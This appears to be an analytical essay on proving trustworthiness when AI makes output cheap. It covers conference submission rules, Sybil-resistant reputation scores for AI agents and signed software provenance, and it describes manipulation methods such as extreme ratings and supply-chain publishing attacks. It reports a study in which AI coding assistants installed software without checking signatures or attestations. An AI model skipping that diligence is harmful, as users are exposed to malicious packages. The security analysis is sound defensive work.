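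The programme committee, which chooses the papers, also expected to be overwhelmed. STOC had about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years, and the committee thought it might get 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or many more if it did nothing. In November 2026 STOC listed 1,665, despite new limits. Some may have dropped out since, because papers without an author's video by November 16 count as withdrawn. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, grew even faster, from 20,000 submissions to 60,000 in a year.

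STOC's rules for 2027, which the committee calls experiments, include the following:

- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions. This is meant to leave the committee enough time to discuss each paper properly.
- Reviewers see the authors' names, because the committee wants authors to stand behind their work.
- All submissions are public. This discourages people from sending in unfinished drafts, and it lets reviewers use AI tools without breaching confidentiality.
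- At least one author must explain the paper in a video of 20 to 30 minutes.

Authors may use AI if they disclose any substantial use, but STOC's *Call for Papers* requires every listed author to be human. The video submitted with a paper must show a human author giving the talk, though AI may help with the slides. The committee says the paper is the main thing under review, but STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk alone. Reviewers could therefore reject a correct proof of an important theorem because none of its authors can explain it. That is harsh if the conference's purpose is to publish the best theorems, but it makes more sense if people attend to ask the authors questions.

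The computer scientist Lance Fortnow thinks the video will show that at least one author understands the paper and make it less tempting to generate papers from a few prompts. In *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), he argues that faking the whole video with AI would be too expensive for now. But he worries that judging papers by their videos will hurt people who aren't native English speakers. The cap may also hurt students with a very active advisor, presumably because the advisor runs out of submissions.

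Academic hiring has the same problem with higher stakes. In *How Will We Judge?* (2026), Fortnow quotes the saying "Deans can't read but they can count", and professors often count papers too. Recommendation letters might help, but many now seem to be AI-generated as well. Fortnow warns that authors' statements about how they used AI will become less reliable once careers depend on them.

He reproduces an appeal in which a group of theory faculty ask hiring committees to consider at most three works from July 2026 onwards, chosen by the candidate, plus any number of earlier ones. They also want committees to test more thoroughly whether candidates understand those works, for example in a "chalk talk" at a blackboard.

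The cut-off date favours people who were already publishing before July 2026, though it seems reasonable to count older papers as better evidence because they were harder to produce. A student who starts now can never have more than three papers considered, while an older rival may have three new ones and ten old ones.

Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), from a meeting of mathematicians at Harvard that October, recommends that departments give less weight to being the first to prove a result, particularly when AI can find the argument with little effort. Departments would give more credit for clear explanations, good new questions and the upkeep of shared projects, and might ask applicants for explanatory videos. AI can help with much of this too, so departments would still need to find out what each applicant had contributed.

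### Caps, names and live tests

A cap on submissions saves reviewers' time, but it doesn't make each paper better evidence about its author. It also limits only the most prolific people, so the total can still grow if more people submit. The three-paper rule in hiring does more, because a candidate gains nothing from a fourth recent paper, but candidates can still generate thirty and pick the best three.

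Some caps on paper submissions and on pull requests to software projects are stricter for newcomers. The *2027 Author Guidelines* for CVPR, a large computer-vision conference, allow each author up to 25 papers, but only one of these may be a paper on which no author has had a paper accepted at certain recognised venues. This keeps out many machine-written papers from unknown authors, but it also keeps out an honest beginner's second paper. Any cap per person depends on stopping people from submitting under several names, which is easier in a small academic field than on GitHub.

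Putting names on papers discourages bad work because a bad paper can damage its author's reputation. A well-known professor will be embarrassed by a bad paper that everyone can read. Someone with no reputation in the field has much less to lose, and a lot to gain if the paper turns out to be good. Names also let reviewers favour famous authors, which anonymous review is supposed to prevent.

Asking authors to explain their work comes closest to meeting Spence's condition that a signal must be harder for the wrong people to send. An author who understands a proof can talk about it for half an hour without much preparation, while one who doesn't has to learn it first. If the second author does learn it, STOC still gets what it wanted, a speaker who can answer questions. A live talk is a stronger test than a recorded one because the audience can interrupt and ask about skipped steps. Neither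 kind tests honesty, since Jia Tan, who put a backdoor in XZ Utils, could probably have given a very good talk about the software.

The main drawback is time. Watching one 25-minute video for each of the 1,665 papers would take about 700 hours, or seven hours for each of the committee's 99 members. That is manageable for a conference, and a department hiring a professor can spend a whole day on each finalist. But on Freelancer.com, the average coding job attracted 63 applications after ChatGPT came out, up from 29. An employer who spoke to every applicant for ten minutes would need more than ten hours to fill a job that pays about $108.

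## The case for reputation scores that extra identities cannot inflate

An AI agent buying a one-cent data lookup doesn't have time to question the sellers, but it can quickly read a score based on their past dealings. These scores still have the problem Douceur described, because someone can use a thousand fake accounts to post glowing reviews.

Defenders of reputation scores answer that a score can be designed to give an account influence only if trust reaches it through links that honest parties chose to make, such as a purchase, a merged pull request or an endorsement. An attacker can have any number of fake accounts praise each other, but this creates no links from honest parties. Honest parties sometimes mistakenly link to an attacker's account, and researchers call such a link an attack edge. With a well-designed score, the harm depends on the number of attack edges, and extra fake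 accounts add little or nothing to it.

### An open registry for AI agents

Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a proposed standard for AI agents, instead lets anyone rate anyone and leaves readers to decide which ratings to believe. Ethereum is a blockchain, a public ledger with identical copies on many computers, and it can run small programs called contracts. Under the standard, one contract gives each agent an identity and a link to a file describing its services. The identity is a token that the agent's owner can transfer. A second contract stores ratings from the agent's clients, and a third is meant to store independent checks of its work.

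The standard's designers knew about Sybil attacks. They warn that ratings are open to manipulation unless the reader filters them by reviewer, and they expect other people to build services that work out which reviewers deserve trust. The standard makes all the ratings public and puts them in the same format. This division of labour is sensible because nobody knows yet how best to score AI agents, and anyone can try a new formula on public ratings, whereas the ratings in a private marketplace belong to its owner.

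In the standard's public design thread, also titled *ERC-8004*, one participant proposed that agents lock up money behind their endorsements of each other. Others preferred to leave this to separate systems built on top of the standard, because developers would want different ones. One participant also objected to a fixed registration fee, since people who didn't want to pay it would set up their own registries.

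### What the registries contained

The registries opened on Ethereum on January 29, 2026, and a few days later on two cheaper blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected everything that people and agents had written to the identity and rating contracts on all three blockchains by May 13. The registries' third contract was not yet running.

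One study found 173,473 registered agents, most of them placeholders. Only 3% of the agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description file that listed at least one service.

Xiong and colleagues then set four conditions that an agent's average rating must meet before anyone can rely on it:

- The ratings measure the same thing on the same scale.
- A few dishonest raters can't move the average wherever they like.
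- Each rating comes from a real dealing between the client and the agent.
- Manipulating the average costs more than the manipulator can gain from it.

The registries met none of them. Clients can enter almost any number as a rating and give it any label. Some give a score out of 100, some out of 5, and some record the agent's revenue in dollars. Even among the 19 ratings on Ethereum labeled "review", the median was 4 and a quarter were 86 or more, so clients were evidently using different scales.

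Clients can attach proof that they paid the agent or gave it a task, but at least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain had neither kind of proof. Some clients may have had real dealings with the agent without attaching proof, but on Base only 6.2% of reviewers had sent any payment of the kind that agents there normally accept.

The table shows how much of the rating activity came from reviewers whom the study flagged as Sybils.

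| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once these are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

A new account on these blockchains needs a little money for transaction fees, and somebody has to send it. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer back to the account that first funded it and flagged reviewers who shared a funder. A shared funder doesn't prove that one person controls the accounts, because a company might fund accounts for many unrelated customers. The method can also miss a careful attacker who funds each account separately. But the largest groups behaved as if one operator ran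 them, working through long lists of agents and giving the same scores under the same labels.

Some of the flagged ratings were hostile. For agents that also had unflagged ratings, the flagged ratings typically raised the agent's average by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

There was little to steal yet. The median agent on Base had received $0.70 in payments that the researchers could attribute to it, which is still 259 times the cost of a rating.

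### How one rating can outweigh 1,552

Suppose an agent has n ratings with a mean of m, so that they add up to nm. One more rating, v, changes the mean to (nm + v)/(n + 1). An attacker who wants the mean to be t therefore needs

v = (n + 1)t − nm

The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9. An attacker can bring that mean down to 0 with a single rating of about −155,000 (1,553 × 0 − 1,552 × 99.9). The contract accepts this rating because it allows values of up to 10³⁸ in either direction.

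An earlier draft of the standard limited ratings to between 0 and 100, which would have blocked this attack. The attacker would then need 1,552 zeros to halve the agent's mean, which would cost about $4.20 at the median price on Base. Replacing the mean with the median doesn't help much either. A median resists a few extreme ratings, but 1,553 zeros would bring this agent's median to 0 for about the same price.

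Most agents' scores are much easier to inflate. With ratings capped at 100, the median agent on each blockchain needed just one more perfect rating to raise its mean to 90.

The designers could fairly object that Xiong and colleagues tested an average over all reviewers, which readers following the standard would not use. But to filter reviewers, readers have to know which ones to keep, and at the time of the study nobody had built the reviewer scores the designers hoped for.

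### Trust has to start somewhere

Judging reviewers by how well they agree with everyone else fails if most of the reviewers are fake. Carefully pooled ratings fail under the same condition. Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, describe Cairn, a service where AI agents rate the tools, data sources and other agents they have used. Ratings lose half their weight every three days, and a single terrible rating lowers a newcomer's score only from 0.5 to 0.458.

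In simulations, Cairn's scores for unreliable agents came within 0.017, on average, of those agents' actual success rates. However, this accuracy depended on an honest majority. As the number of agents giving false bad ratings approached the number of honest ones, nearly all the honest agents began to receive bad scores. An attacker who can open accounts for free can create enough of them to outnumber the honest agents.

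EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina proposed in 2003 for file-sharing networks, gives more weight to the opinions of participants who are themselves trusted. Each participant divides one unit of trust among those who have served it well. The scoring works as if a token moved through the network at random, always passing to someone its current holder trusts, and more often to those the holder trusts more. A participant's score is the share of time it holds the token.

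A group of fake accounts could trap this token. If honest participants trust the group even slightly and its members trust only each other, the token eventually enters and never leaves, so the group ends up with all the trust. EigenTrust prevents this with a short list of participants whom everyone trusts in advance. At every step, the token has a fixed chance of jumping back to someone on the list.

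Suppose this chance is 20%. When the token is with an honest participant and doesn't jump, it has a 1% chance of moving to a fake account. If x is the share of time it spends among the fakes, then

x = 0.8 × (x + 0.01 × (1 − x))

which gives an x of about 3.8%. The number of fake accounts isn't in the equation, so ten of them would share 3.8% of the trust and so would ten million. It does matter where the token jumps. If it jumped to a random account instead of one on the list, ten million fakes would catch it almost every time.

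Cheng and Friedman proved in 2005 that a useful score needs some starting point of this kind. They considered symmetric scores, which depend only on the pattern of links between participants. An attacker can use fake accounts to build a copy of the whole network. One of the fakes then occupies the same position as the most trusted honest participant, so a symmetric score must rate them equally. The only symmetric scores that resist this attack are those that rate everybody the same.

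A score that starts from the observer, however, gives no trust to anyone in the copy, because the observer is in the real network and has no links to the copy. Cheng and Friedman showed that some scores of this kind resist Sybils. The drawback is that an agent no longer has one public score. Two observers may see different scores for it, and an observer who trusts nobody yet won't see any.

### Maximum flow

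The simplest score of this kind models trust as a flow through links between participants. Each link's capacity is the most trust that one participant extends to another. A stranger's score is the largest amount of trust that can flow from the observer to the stranger without exceeding any link's capacity.

Suppose Ana trusts Ben and Chloe with 5 each. Ben trusts a developer named Dev with 3, and Chloe trusts him with 4, so Ana's score for Dev is 7. Chloe also mistakenly trusts an attacker, Mallory, with 1. Mallory creates 1,000 fake accounts and has each of them trust all the others with 1,000. Any trust they get from Ana has to pass through the link from Chloe to Mallory, so they can collect only 1 between them, and a million accounts would get no more.

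This follows from the theorem that the maximum flow equals the smallest total capacity of links whose removal would cut the observer off from the target. Mallory can add as many links as she likes among her own accounts, but removing Chloe's one link still cuts them all off. If Ben made the same mistake as Chloe, the limit would rise to 2.

The limit applies to the fake accounts as a group. If Ana looks them up one at a time, each has a score of 1, because each could use the whole link by itself. A forum that let every account with a score of 1 post one message would therefore let Mallory post a thousand. To prevent this, the forum would have to track how much of each link's capacity earlier messages had used.

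### SybilLimit and real friendships

Yu and colleagues designed SybilLimit, published in 2008, for social networks, where a link is a friendship. Each participant sends out random walks from friend to friend. Roughly speaking, an observer accepts a stranger if one of the stranger's walks ends on the same link as one of the observer's own. Fake accounts have trouble passing this test because their walks must cross an attack edge to reach the honest part of the network.

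In a network of n honest participants, SybilLimit accepts on the order of log n fake accounts per attack edge, provided there aren't too many attack edges. In its designers' experiments with a million participants, it accepted about ten per attack edge.

The guarantee assumes that a short random walk can end up almost anywhere in the honest part of the network and that attackers find it hard to befriend honest people. Mohaisen, Yun and Kim measured real social networks in 2010 and found that walks often needed to be much longer than such designs had assumed. Honest people in a fairly isolated group, such as a small language community, can therefore look like Sybils.

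The assumption about friendship held up even worse. In a 2011 study, Boshmaf and colleagues ran 102 automated accounts on Facebook for eight weeks and sent 8,570 friend requests. People accepted 3,055, or about 30 per fake account. If every fake account has 30 attack edges, a limit of ten fake accounts per attack edge keeps none of them out. Yang and colleagues found that fake accounts on the Chinese social network Renren mostly befriended ordinary users instead of forming the tight clusters that such defences look for.

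These results are consistent with SybilLimit's mathematics, but they show that people accept friend requests too easily for a friendship to be good evidence of trust. The results also date from long before AI models could keep up a friendly correspondence.

### Anduin: payments as links

People are more careful with money. In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) calculate scores from payments made through x402, a system that lets AI agents pay for an online service when they request it. They collected about 66 million payments, worth $6.1 million in total, from March 23 to August 26, 2026.

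Suppose a buyer is looking for a new weather service. Anduin starts from the providers she already pays, finds their other customers, and checks which weather services those customers pay for. Trust flows from the buyer to a provider she knows, then to another of that provider's customers, then to the new provider. The capacity of each link is the amount of money paid.

An attacker who runs a weather service can create fake customers and have them pay it any amount, losing only the transaction fees. But a fake customer becomes part of a route only by paying a provider that the buyer uses, and the attacker doesn't get that money back. Ramji and colleagues prove that an attacker who spends m dollars on such payments can't get a score above m, however many fake customers share the spending.

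Plain maximum flow ranked providers poorly because it gave tied scores for 78% of buyers. If a buyer has spent $4 in total, no provider can score above 4, and many reach that cap. The researchers' preferred version relaxes the cap. Suppose the buyer spent the $4 with one provider, and two of that provider's other customers also pay the same new provider. The first customer pays each provider $8, and the second pays each $1. Because two customers support the new provider, the preferred version doubles the capacity of the buyer's $4 link, and the new provider scores 8 instead of 4. The limit of m dollars still holds.

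Ramji and colleagues tested the rankings on 813 buyers who went on to pay an established provider that was new to them. Each buyer had about 380 candidates on average. Anduin put the provider the buyer chose in first place in 22.8% of cases, compared with 3.7% for ranking by number of customers. Simply counting the fellow customers who used a provider did slightly better than Anduin, at 23.2%, but was far cheaper to manipulate. The table shows the least an attacker would have to spend.

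| The attacker's aim | Counting fellow customers | Anduin |
|---|---|---|
| First place for all 813 buyers | $358 | $8,259 |
| Top 5 for all 813 buyers | $138 | $1,661 |
| Top 25 for all 813 buyers | $50 | $554 |
| First place for the 79 biggest buyers | $53 | $5,490 |
| First place for the biggest buyer | $1.86 | $291 |

The 813 buyers had spent $41,331 over the previous 90 days, and first place in all their rankings cost an attacker 20% of that amount. A place in everyone's top 25 cost only 1.3%, which matters if agents compare several providers before they choose. The biggest buyer had spent $12,612, and first place in that buyer's ranking cost only 2.3% of this. The net cost could be lower still if the attacker can use the services the money buys.

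The proof holds only if no honest buyer has ever paid the attacker. Once an honest buyer has, her payments can carry trust to the attacker's service even if the attacker spends nothing on fake customers.

### AgentValve: a cap on the money at risk

A ranking helps an agent choose a provider but doesn't tell it how much money to risk. Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026), in *AgentValve*, apply maximum flow to the payments themselves. Before an agent can pay a stranger $5, someone has to find one or more paths of trust links between them with $5 of unused capacity. A contract checks the paths, reserves the capacity so that no other payment can use it, and transfers the money. What happens next depends on the buyer:

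- If the buyer is satisfied, the contract frees the capacity and adds $5 to a direct link from the buyer to the provider.
- If the buyer complains, the reserved capacity disappears for good.
- If the buyer is neutral or doesn't respond in time, the contract frees the capacity and adds nothing.

At any moment, the money that honest buyers have at risk with dishonest providers can't exceed the combined capacity of the attack edges. Zhang and colleagues tested this with up to 10,000 fake accounts behind a single attack edge of capacity 1, and the amount at risk stayed at 1. It rose to 10,000 under two simpler rules, which set the spending limit by the number of good ratings or the value of past sales.

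The cap also blocks honest payments. The researchers built a test network of 1,055 accounts from real Ethereum transfers and tried to route payments between random pairs. With generous limits on the length and number of paths, half the payments went through. Another 44% were impossible under any limits because there wasn't enough trust between the two parties. In a denser simulated network of 8,192 accounts, all payments went through under the same limits. A new provider can get its first link by paying a non-refundable fee equal to the link's capacity.

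An attacker can also pose as a buyer and complain about good service to destroy trust between honest parties. The contract limits this too, because the attacker must first pay honest providers to get any capacity leading into the honest part of the network. If paths can have at most ten links, each dollar paid to them lets the attacker destroy no more than nine dollars of capacity between honest parties. The attacker can still block a path for a while by making a payment and not responding until the deadline, and can do this repeatedly.

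Zhang and colleagues point out that the cap doesn't limit losses over time. Satisfied buyers add capacity, including to dishonest providers. A buyer who doesn't notice a fraud before the deadline leaves the old capacity in place, so the provider can cheat again.

### Good Egg and ARMS

Merged pull requests can also serve as links. Good Egg, an open-source tool, helps GitHub maintainers judge the contributor behind a new pull request. It calculates a score relative to the project receiving the request, based on the contributor's merged pull requests in other projects. An attacker therefore gains nothing by creating a thousand accounts without merges. But the merges have to come from independent maintainers, because otherwise an attacker could merge his own work, just as Anduin's attacker pays his own weather service.

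*ARMS* (Kalu, Okorafor and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score, not yet built at the time, for how well a contributor handles security. The score would combine seven signals, including how quickly contributors fix vulnerabilities in their code, whether they rely on components with known vulnerabilities, and whether their projects use automatic security checks. It would then account for how long the contributor has been active and how well connected they are to other developers. A low score would lead to a closer review, not automatic rejection, and maintainers would treat a missing history as unknown instead of bad.

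Fake accounts can supply plenty of connections, so the score is vulnerable unless it counts only those that lead back to someone the maintainer trusts.

Kalu and colleagues, using XZ Utils as an example, argue that Jia Tan would have scored poorly when Tan joined the project in October 2021, because the account was only nine months old and had little public work. That is probably right, but many honest newcomers would have scored just as poorly. By the time Tan added the backdoor, the account was three years old and would have scored well on at least tenure and connections. Kalu and colleagues accept that no reputation system stops an insider who deliberately builds trust, though they note that such attacks take a lot of effort.

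### When useful work earns real links

AI makes it easier to earn links from honest parties, because an agent can do useful work for them. Kai Gritun did this with fixes that maintainers of major projects merged. Such a link reflects real work when the maintainer makes it. But if the agent's operator turns out to be dishonest, the link was an attack edge from the start, and no formula could have identified it from the pattern of links.

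The mathematical results still hold, because they limit the harm per attack edge. But the number of attack edges used to depend on how much useful work a dishonest person could do, and now depends more on how much computing they can afford. If SybilLimit let in ten fake accounts per attack edge, an attacker who had earned ten edges could add 100 fakes, and one who had earned 1,000 could add 10,000.

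Under AgentValve's rules, a provider could sell a buyer 100 good reports at $1 each, using an AI model that writes them for 10 cents apiece. The provider would make $90 and also gain $100 of capacity on its link from the buyer. It could then accept a $100 order and deliver nothing. This provider would act like Tadelis's opportunist, but would profit from the honest sales as well as the fraud.

One remedy is to let trust grow more slowly than sales. If each dollar of good sales added only ten cents of capacity, the same 100 reports would let the provider steal about $10. It could make $90 by selling another 100 reports, so cheating would no longer pay as long as the buyer kept ordering. But honest providers would have to sell ten times as much before they could accept a large order.

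Defenders of these scores can also reply that a reputation system is meant to reward useful work. The buyer got 100 good reports, and the provider's record was good evidence that the next $1 report would be good too, but much weaker evidence about a $100 order. Scoring small and large jobs separately gives an attacker less to gain from easy work, though a newcomer then has to build a record for each kind of job.

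Links also have to be made with some care. Chard and colleagues had an AI model judge comments by 5,000 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The correlation between an agent's karma, the site's measure of popularity, and the judged quality of its comments was only 0.02. If honest agents give approval this casually, an attacker can earn it without doing good work.

Finally, a score can fall quickly once a trusted party starts to cheat. In Chard and colleagues' simulations, which assumed that clients noticed and reported wrong answers, Cairn caught 95% of the agents that switched from correct answers to wrong ones. A quick drop in score works against a provider that cheats on one small order after another, but a backdoor like the one in XZ Utils can do its damage before anyone has a reason to leave a bad rating.

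## The case for signed provenance

Before installing a software package, someone can check whether it really came from the project whose name is on it, without relying on anyone's opinion of its author. Defenders of signed provenance argue that this check is much harder to fool than a track record. An attacker can fake a track record by backdating commits, buying stars and merging his own pull requests. But to sign a package as a particular project's work, he needs control of the identity that signs for that project, and creating more accounts doesn't help him get it.

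The check matters because maintainers on npm and on PyPI, the main registry for Python, build packages themselves and upload the finished files. The registry therefore has no authoritative record of how a file was made, as Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*. Someone who steals a maintainer's password can upload malware under a trusted name without changing the project's public source code.

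Some maintainers sign their releases with their own long-lived keys. When GitHub brought provenance to npm, it argued that this was not enough, because someone can steal the key and the signature doesn't verifiably link the package to its source code. PyPI (2024) reviewed the old signatures on its packages and found many that neither it nor its users could verify. It now checks each attestation when a maintainer uploads it and rejects any that fail.

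### From build job to signature

Sigstore, a public signing service that npm and PyPI both use, does away with keys that somebody has to keep safe for years. Suppose a project builds its releases on GitHub Actions, where GitHub's machines follow a list of instructions, called a workflow, stored in the project's repository. Sigstore's documentation describes the steps:

1. The build job gets an identity token from GitHub. The token is a short-lived signed message that states which repository and workflow the job belongs to.
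2. Sigstore's client program, running inside the job, creates a new pair of keys. It sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that links the public key to the repository and workflow. The certificate soon expires.
4. The client signs the package with the private key, then discards the key. For provenance, it signs a statement containing the package's digital fingerprint, the exact version of the source code and the build steps.
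5. The client adds the fingerprint, signature and certificate to Rekor, a public log that accepts new entries but lets nobody change or delete old ones.
6. The user's software checks that the signature matches the package, that Fulcio issued the certificate, and that the signing took place while the certificate was valid. It then compares the repository and workflow on the certificate with the ones the user expects.

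Most of the protection comes from that last comparison. The certificate for undici, a JavaScript library, lists the repository nodejs/undici, the workflow file release.yml and the branch main. An attacker can get an equally valid certificate for his own repository, so a user who checks only that a valid signature exists learns very little. The user has to know already which repository to expect, perhaps from the project's website or earlier releases.

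The public log helps when an attacker gets hold of the right identity. According to Sigstore's *Security model*, Fulcio may then issue certificates to the wrong person. Such a certificate is useless until it appears in a public log, where the real owner can see it, but somebody has to monitor the log. The records also help after an attack. Ultralytics, a Python project, was using attestations when attackers compromised it in 2024, and Martin-Jones, in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*, credits the attestations with helping responders work out what the attackers had done.

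Many registries also accept the build job's identity token in place of a password, which they call trusted publishing. According to GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025), PyPI introduced it in April 2023, RubyGems (for the Ruby language) in December 2023, and npm and crates.io (for Rust) in July 2025. Sigstore explains that PyPI projects using trusted publishing with the standard GitHub workflow get attestations by default. Their authors therefore do almost no extra work to get an attestation, which helps adoption but makes attestations less useful as a sign of effort.

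All of this relies on nobody being able to work out a private key from the public one. Users' software trusts Sigstore because it holds copies of Fulcio's root certificate and Rekor's public key. Anyone who broke the algorithms behind them could forge signatures. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, so it is unclear whether Sigstore is affected.

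### SLSA levels 2 and 3

Provenance is only as reliable as the machine that produced it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry standard that grades build systems on how reliable their provenance is.

At SLSA level 2, a hosted platform runs the build and authenticates the provenance. According to SLSA, this ties a package to its real repository, so an attacker who registers an impostor package cannot produce provenance from that repository. Level 2 does not require the platform to isolate builds from one another or from the signing credentials.

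Level 3 requires that one build cannot influence another, for instance through stored files that both use, and that the steps of a build cannot reach the credentials that sign its provenance. Users of a level 2 build have to trust every developer who can influence it, whereas at level 3 they can trust the platform instead. But GitHub projects currently reach level 3 by calling a shared workflow, so their users have to trust whoever controls that workflow, which they may not expect.

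Both levels concern the step from source code to package. If a maintainer adds a backdoor to the source, a level 3 platform will still build it into the package.

### How many packages have attestations

Estimates of adoption range from 2% to more than half, mainly because researchers and registries count different things. Solarin and colleagues looked at four whole registries (crates.io, npm, PyPI and RubyGems), including packages that nobody has updated for years. PyPI (2025) counted the year's uploads, so projects that release often count for more. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) sampled npm packages with at least four releases between April 2024 and September 2026.

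| What the source counted | Share with attestations |
|---|---|
| All packages on each of four registries, 2026 | 2.0% to 6.6%, depending on the registry |
| Uploads to PyPI in 2025 | 17% |
| Random npm packages that release regularly | 25.9% |
| Popular npm packages that release regularly | 51.4% |

A typical package on a registry has no attestation, though about half of popular, active npm packages have one. Attestations on those packages are still much more common than signed commits, which most developers have never made.

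Whether people sign software depends partly on how easy it is. Kalu, Chen and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 security practitioners about Sigstore for *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing*. The service spared them the work of managing keys, but they had trouble fitting it into existing systems. Some also had concerns about privacy, since Sigstore's public log is awkward for a company's internal releases.

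### How many users check them

An attestation protects a user only if somebody checks it. npm's installer leaves this to the user, who has to run a separate command, "npm audit signatures" (npm, *Viewing package provenance*). npm's *Verifying registry signatures* puts installation before the check. That order is risky. For years, a package could run its own scripts during installation, so malware could act before the user ran the check. npm turned these scripts off by default in July 2026.

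There seems to be no public count of how many people run the command, but there is a good measurement for AI coding assistants, which now install much of the software that developers use. In *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, Shan (2026) gave assistants copies of six real research projects and asked them to install the software. Some copies had no provenance files. Others had a signed release, a build attestation, a list of components or a statement of the project's official channels, and some had a signature or attestation from the wrong party.

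In 1,911 of 1,920 trials with three models, the assistant decided whether to install without opening any of these files. The nine exceptions were all among the 360 trials with Claude Sonnet 5. Shan then ran 194 trials with three stronger models, which opened a file only once. Claude Fable 5, the most capable and the most expensive at about a dollar per trial, opened none in 50 trials.

Opening a file is also a very weak check. No assistant in any of the 2,114 trials ran a command to verify a signature or attestation, so a signature from the wrong party was as good as one from the right party.

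Shan's trials show that an assistant will not verify software unprompted, even when the evidence is in the folder it was given. They do not show what it would do if its user told it to verify the software first. The assistants also could not have looked anything up in Rekor or on a registry, because Shan gave them a local copy on a machine with no internet access. Shan concludes that the program running the assistant should do the checking, which seems right because a program can block an installation every time.

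pnpm, an alternative to npm's own installer, already has such a check. Since November 2025, users have been able to turn on a rule that refuses any version of a package with weaker publication evidence than an earlier version had. The rule ranks trusted publishing highest, then provenance, then no evidence. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories with the rule turned on.

The rule can block legitimate releases, because honest maintainers sometimes publish by hand. With the version of pnpm that Santos-Grueiro tested first, 16 of the 1,000 most-downloaded npm packages would not install at their latest version. Fourteen of them failed because of one release of semver, a small library that many packages rely on. In 2023 a semver maintainer had copied a security fix to an older line of the software and published it without provenance. Of the repositories that use the rule, 994 now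 make an exception for that release.

Checking the signer's full identity causes even more false alarms. Santos-Grueiro looked at packages with at least two releases signed through Sigstore and found that the identity changed at least once in 75.8% of them. Most of these changes were harmless, since the certificate includes the branch or tag of the source code and many projects make a new tag for every release. When he ignored branches and tags, the figure fell to 13.9%.

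### axios: the evidence was missing

On March 31, 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of axios, a JavaScript library that programs use to request data over the web. *Batten Down Your Packages* (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026) reports that axios has over 100 million downloads a week and attributes the attack to a North Korean group.

*Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) reproduces the lead maintainer's account of how the attackers deceived him. They posed as the founder of a real company, invited him to a convincing fake Slack workspace, and set up a video meeting. In the meeting, he saw a message saying that something on his computer was out of date. He installed the missing item, which was malware that gave the attackers his npm credentials. npm removed the malicious versions about three hours after the first one appeared.

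In that time, an OpenAI build job downloaded the malicious code, and the company then replaced the certificates it uses to sign its Mac apps, according to Adventures in Nodeland's *Why "Trusted Publishing" Can't Save Us from Social Engineering* (2026).

The malicious axios versions appear to have lacked provenance. npm has deleted them, so nobody can look them up now, but Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026) quotes the registry's records from the time. The last good version, 1.14.0, came from GitHub Actions through trusted publishing. The malicious 1.14.1 came directly from the maintainer's account, and its record has no trusted publisher and a changed email address for the maintainer. Neither malicious version has provenance in Santos-Grueiro's reconstruction of the attack.

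So anyone who compared 1.14.1 with 1.14.0 could have seen that something was wrong. npm accepted 1.14.1 anyway because it had no rule rejecting packages without provenance, as VentureBeat notes. The other malicious release, 0.30.4, was harder to spot because the maintainers still published that older line with a long-lived token, and their own 0.30.3 had no provenance either. pnpm's rule flags both malicious versions because it compares each release with all earlier ones, but for the same reason it also blocks the legitimate 0.30.3.

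Adventures in Nodeland argues instead that if axios had used trusted publishing, the malicious release would have carried a valid attestation, because the attacker fully controlled the maintainer's computer. But the registry's records show that axios did use trusted publishing for its main release line and that the attacker bypassed it.

The worry behind the argument is still sound. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 attacks in which stolen credentials were used to publish 41 malicious releases. pnpm's rule flags 17 of these releases, all from packages whose earlier releases carried evidence. He estimates that the attackers could have got 15 of the 17 past the rule with the access they already had. For 13 of them, provenance from the attacker's own repository would have been enough, because the rule checks only that provenance exists, not which repository it points to. For the other two, the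 axios releases, the attacker controlled the npm account and could have named a new trusted publisher.

In the 90 days before and after these attacks, the affected packages had 874 ordinary releases, and the rule flags 60 of them. On the same data, it therefore passes 93% of honest releases and 59% of malicious ones. That gives a rough likelihood ratio of 1.6, so a release that passes is only slightly more likely to be honest. A flag is more informative. Its ratio is 0.069/0.415, or about 0.17, which cuts the odds that a release is honest to about a sixth. But if only one release in 10,000 is malicious, the odds that a flagged release is honest are still about 1,700 to 1. These ratios come from a handful of attacks, and 56 of the 60 false alarms come from one project that adopted attestations after it was attacked, so another sample could give quite different numbers.

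### TanStack: the evidence was valid

On May 11, 2026, six weeks after the axios attack, attackers bypassed provenance by compromising the legitimate build process of TanStack, a JavaScript project, and using it to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages. It took them six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026).

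The malicious packages carried valid attestations that correctly listed TanStack's repository, its release workflow and its main branch. A user who followed every step of the Sigstore procedure, including comparing the source with the expected one, would have accepted them. pnpm's rule wouldn't have helped, because the evidence was no weaker than before.

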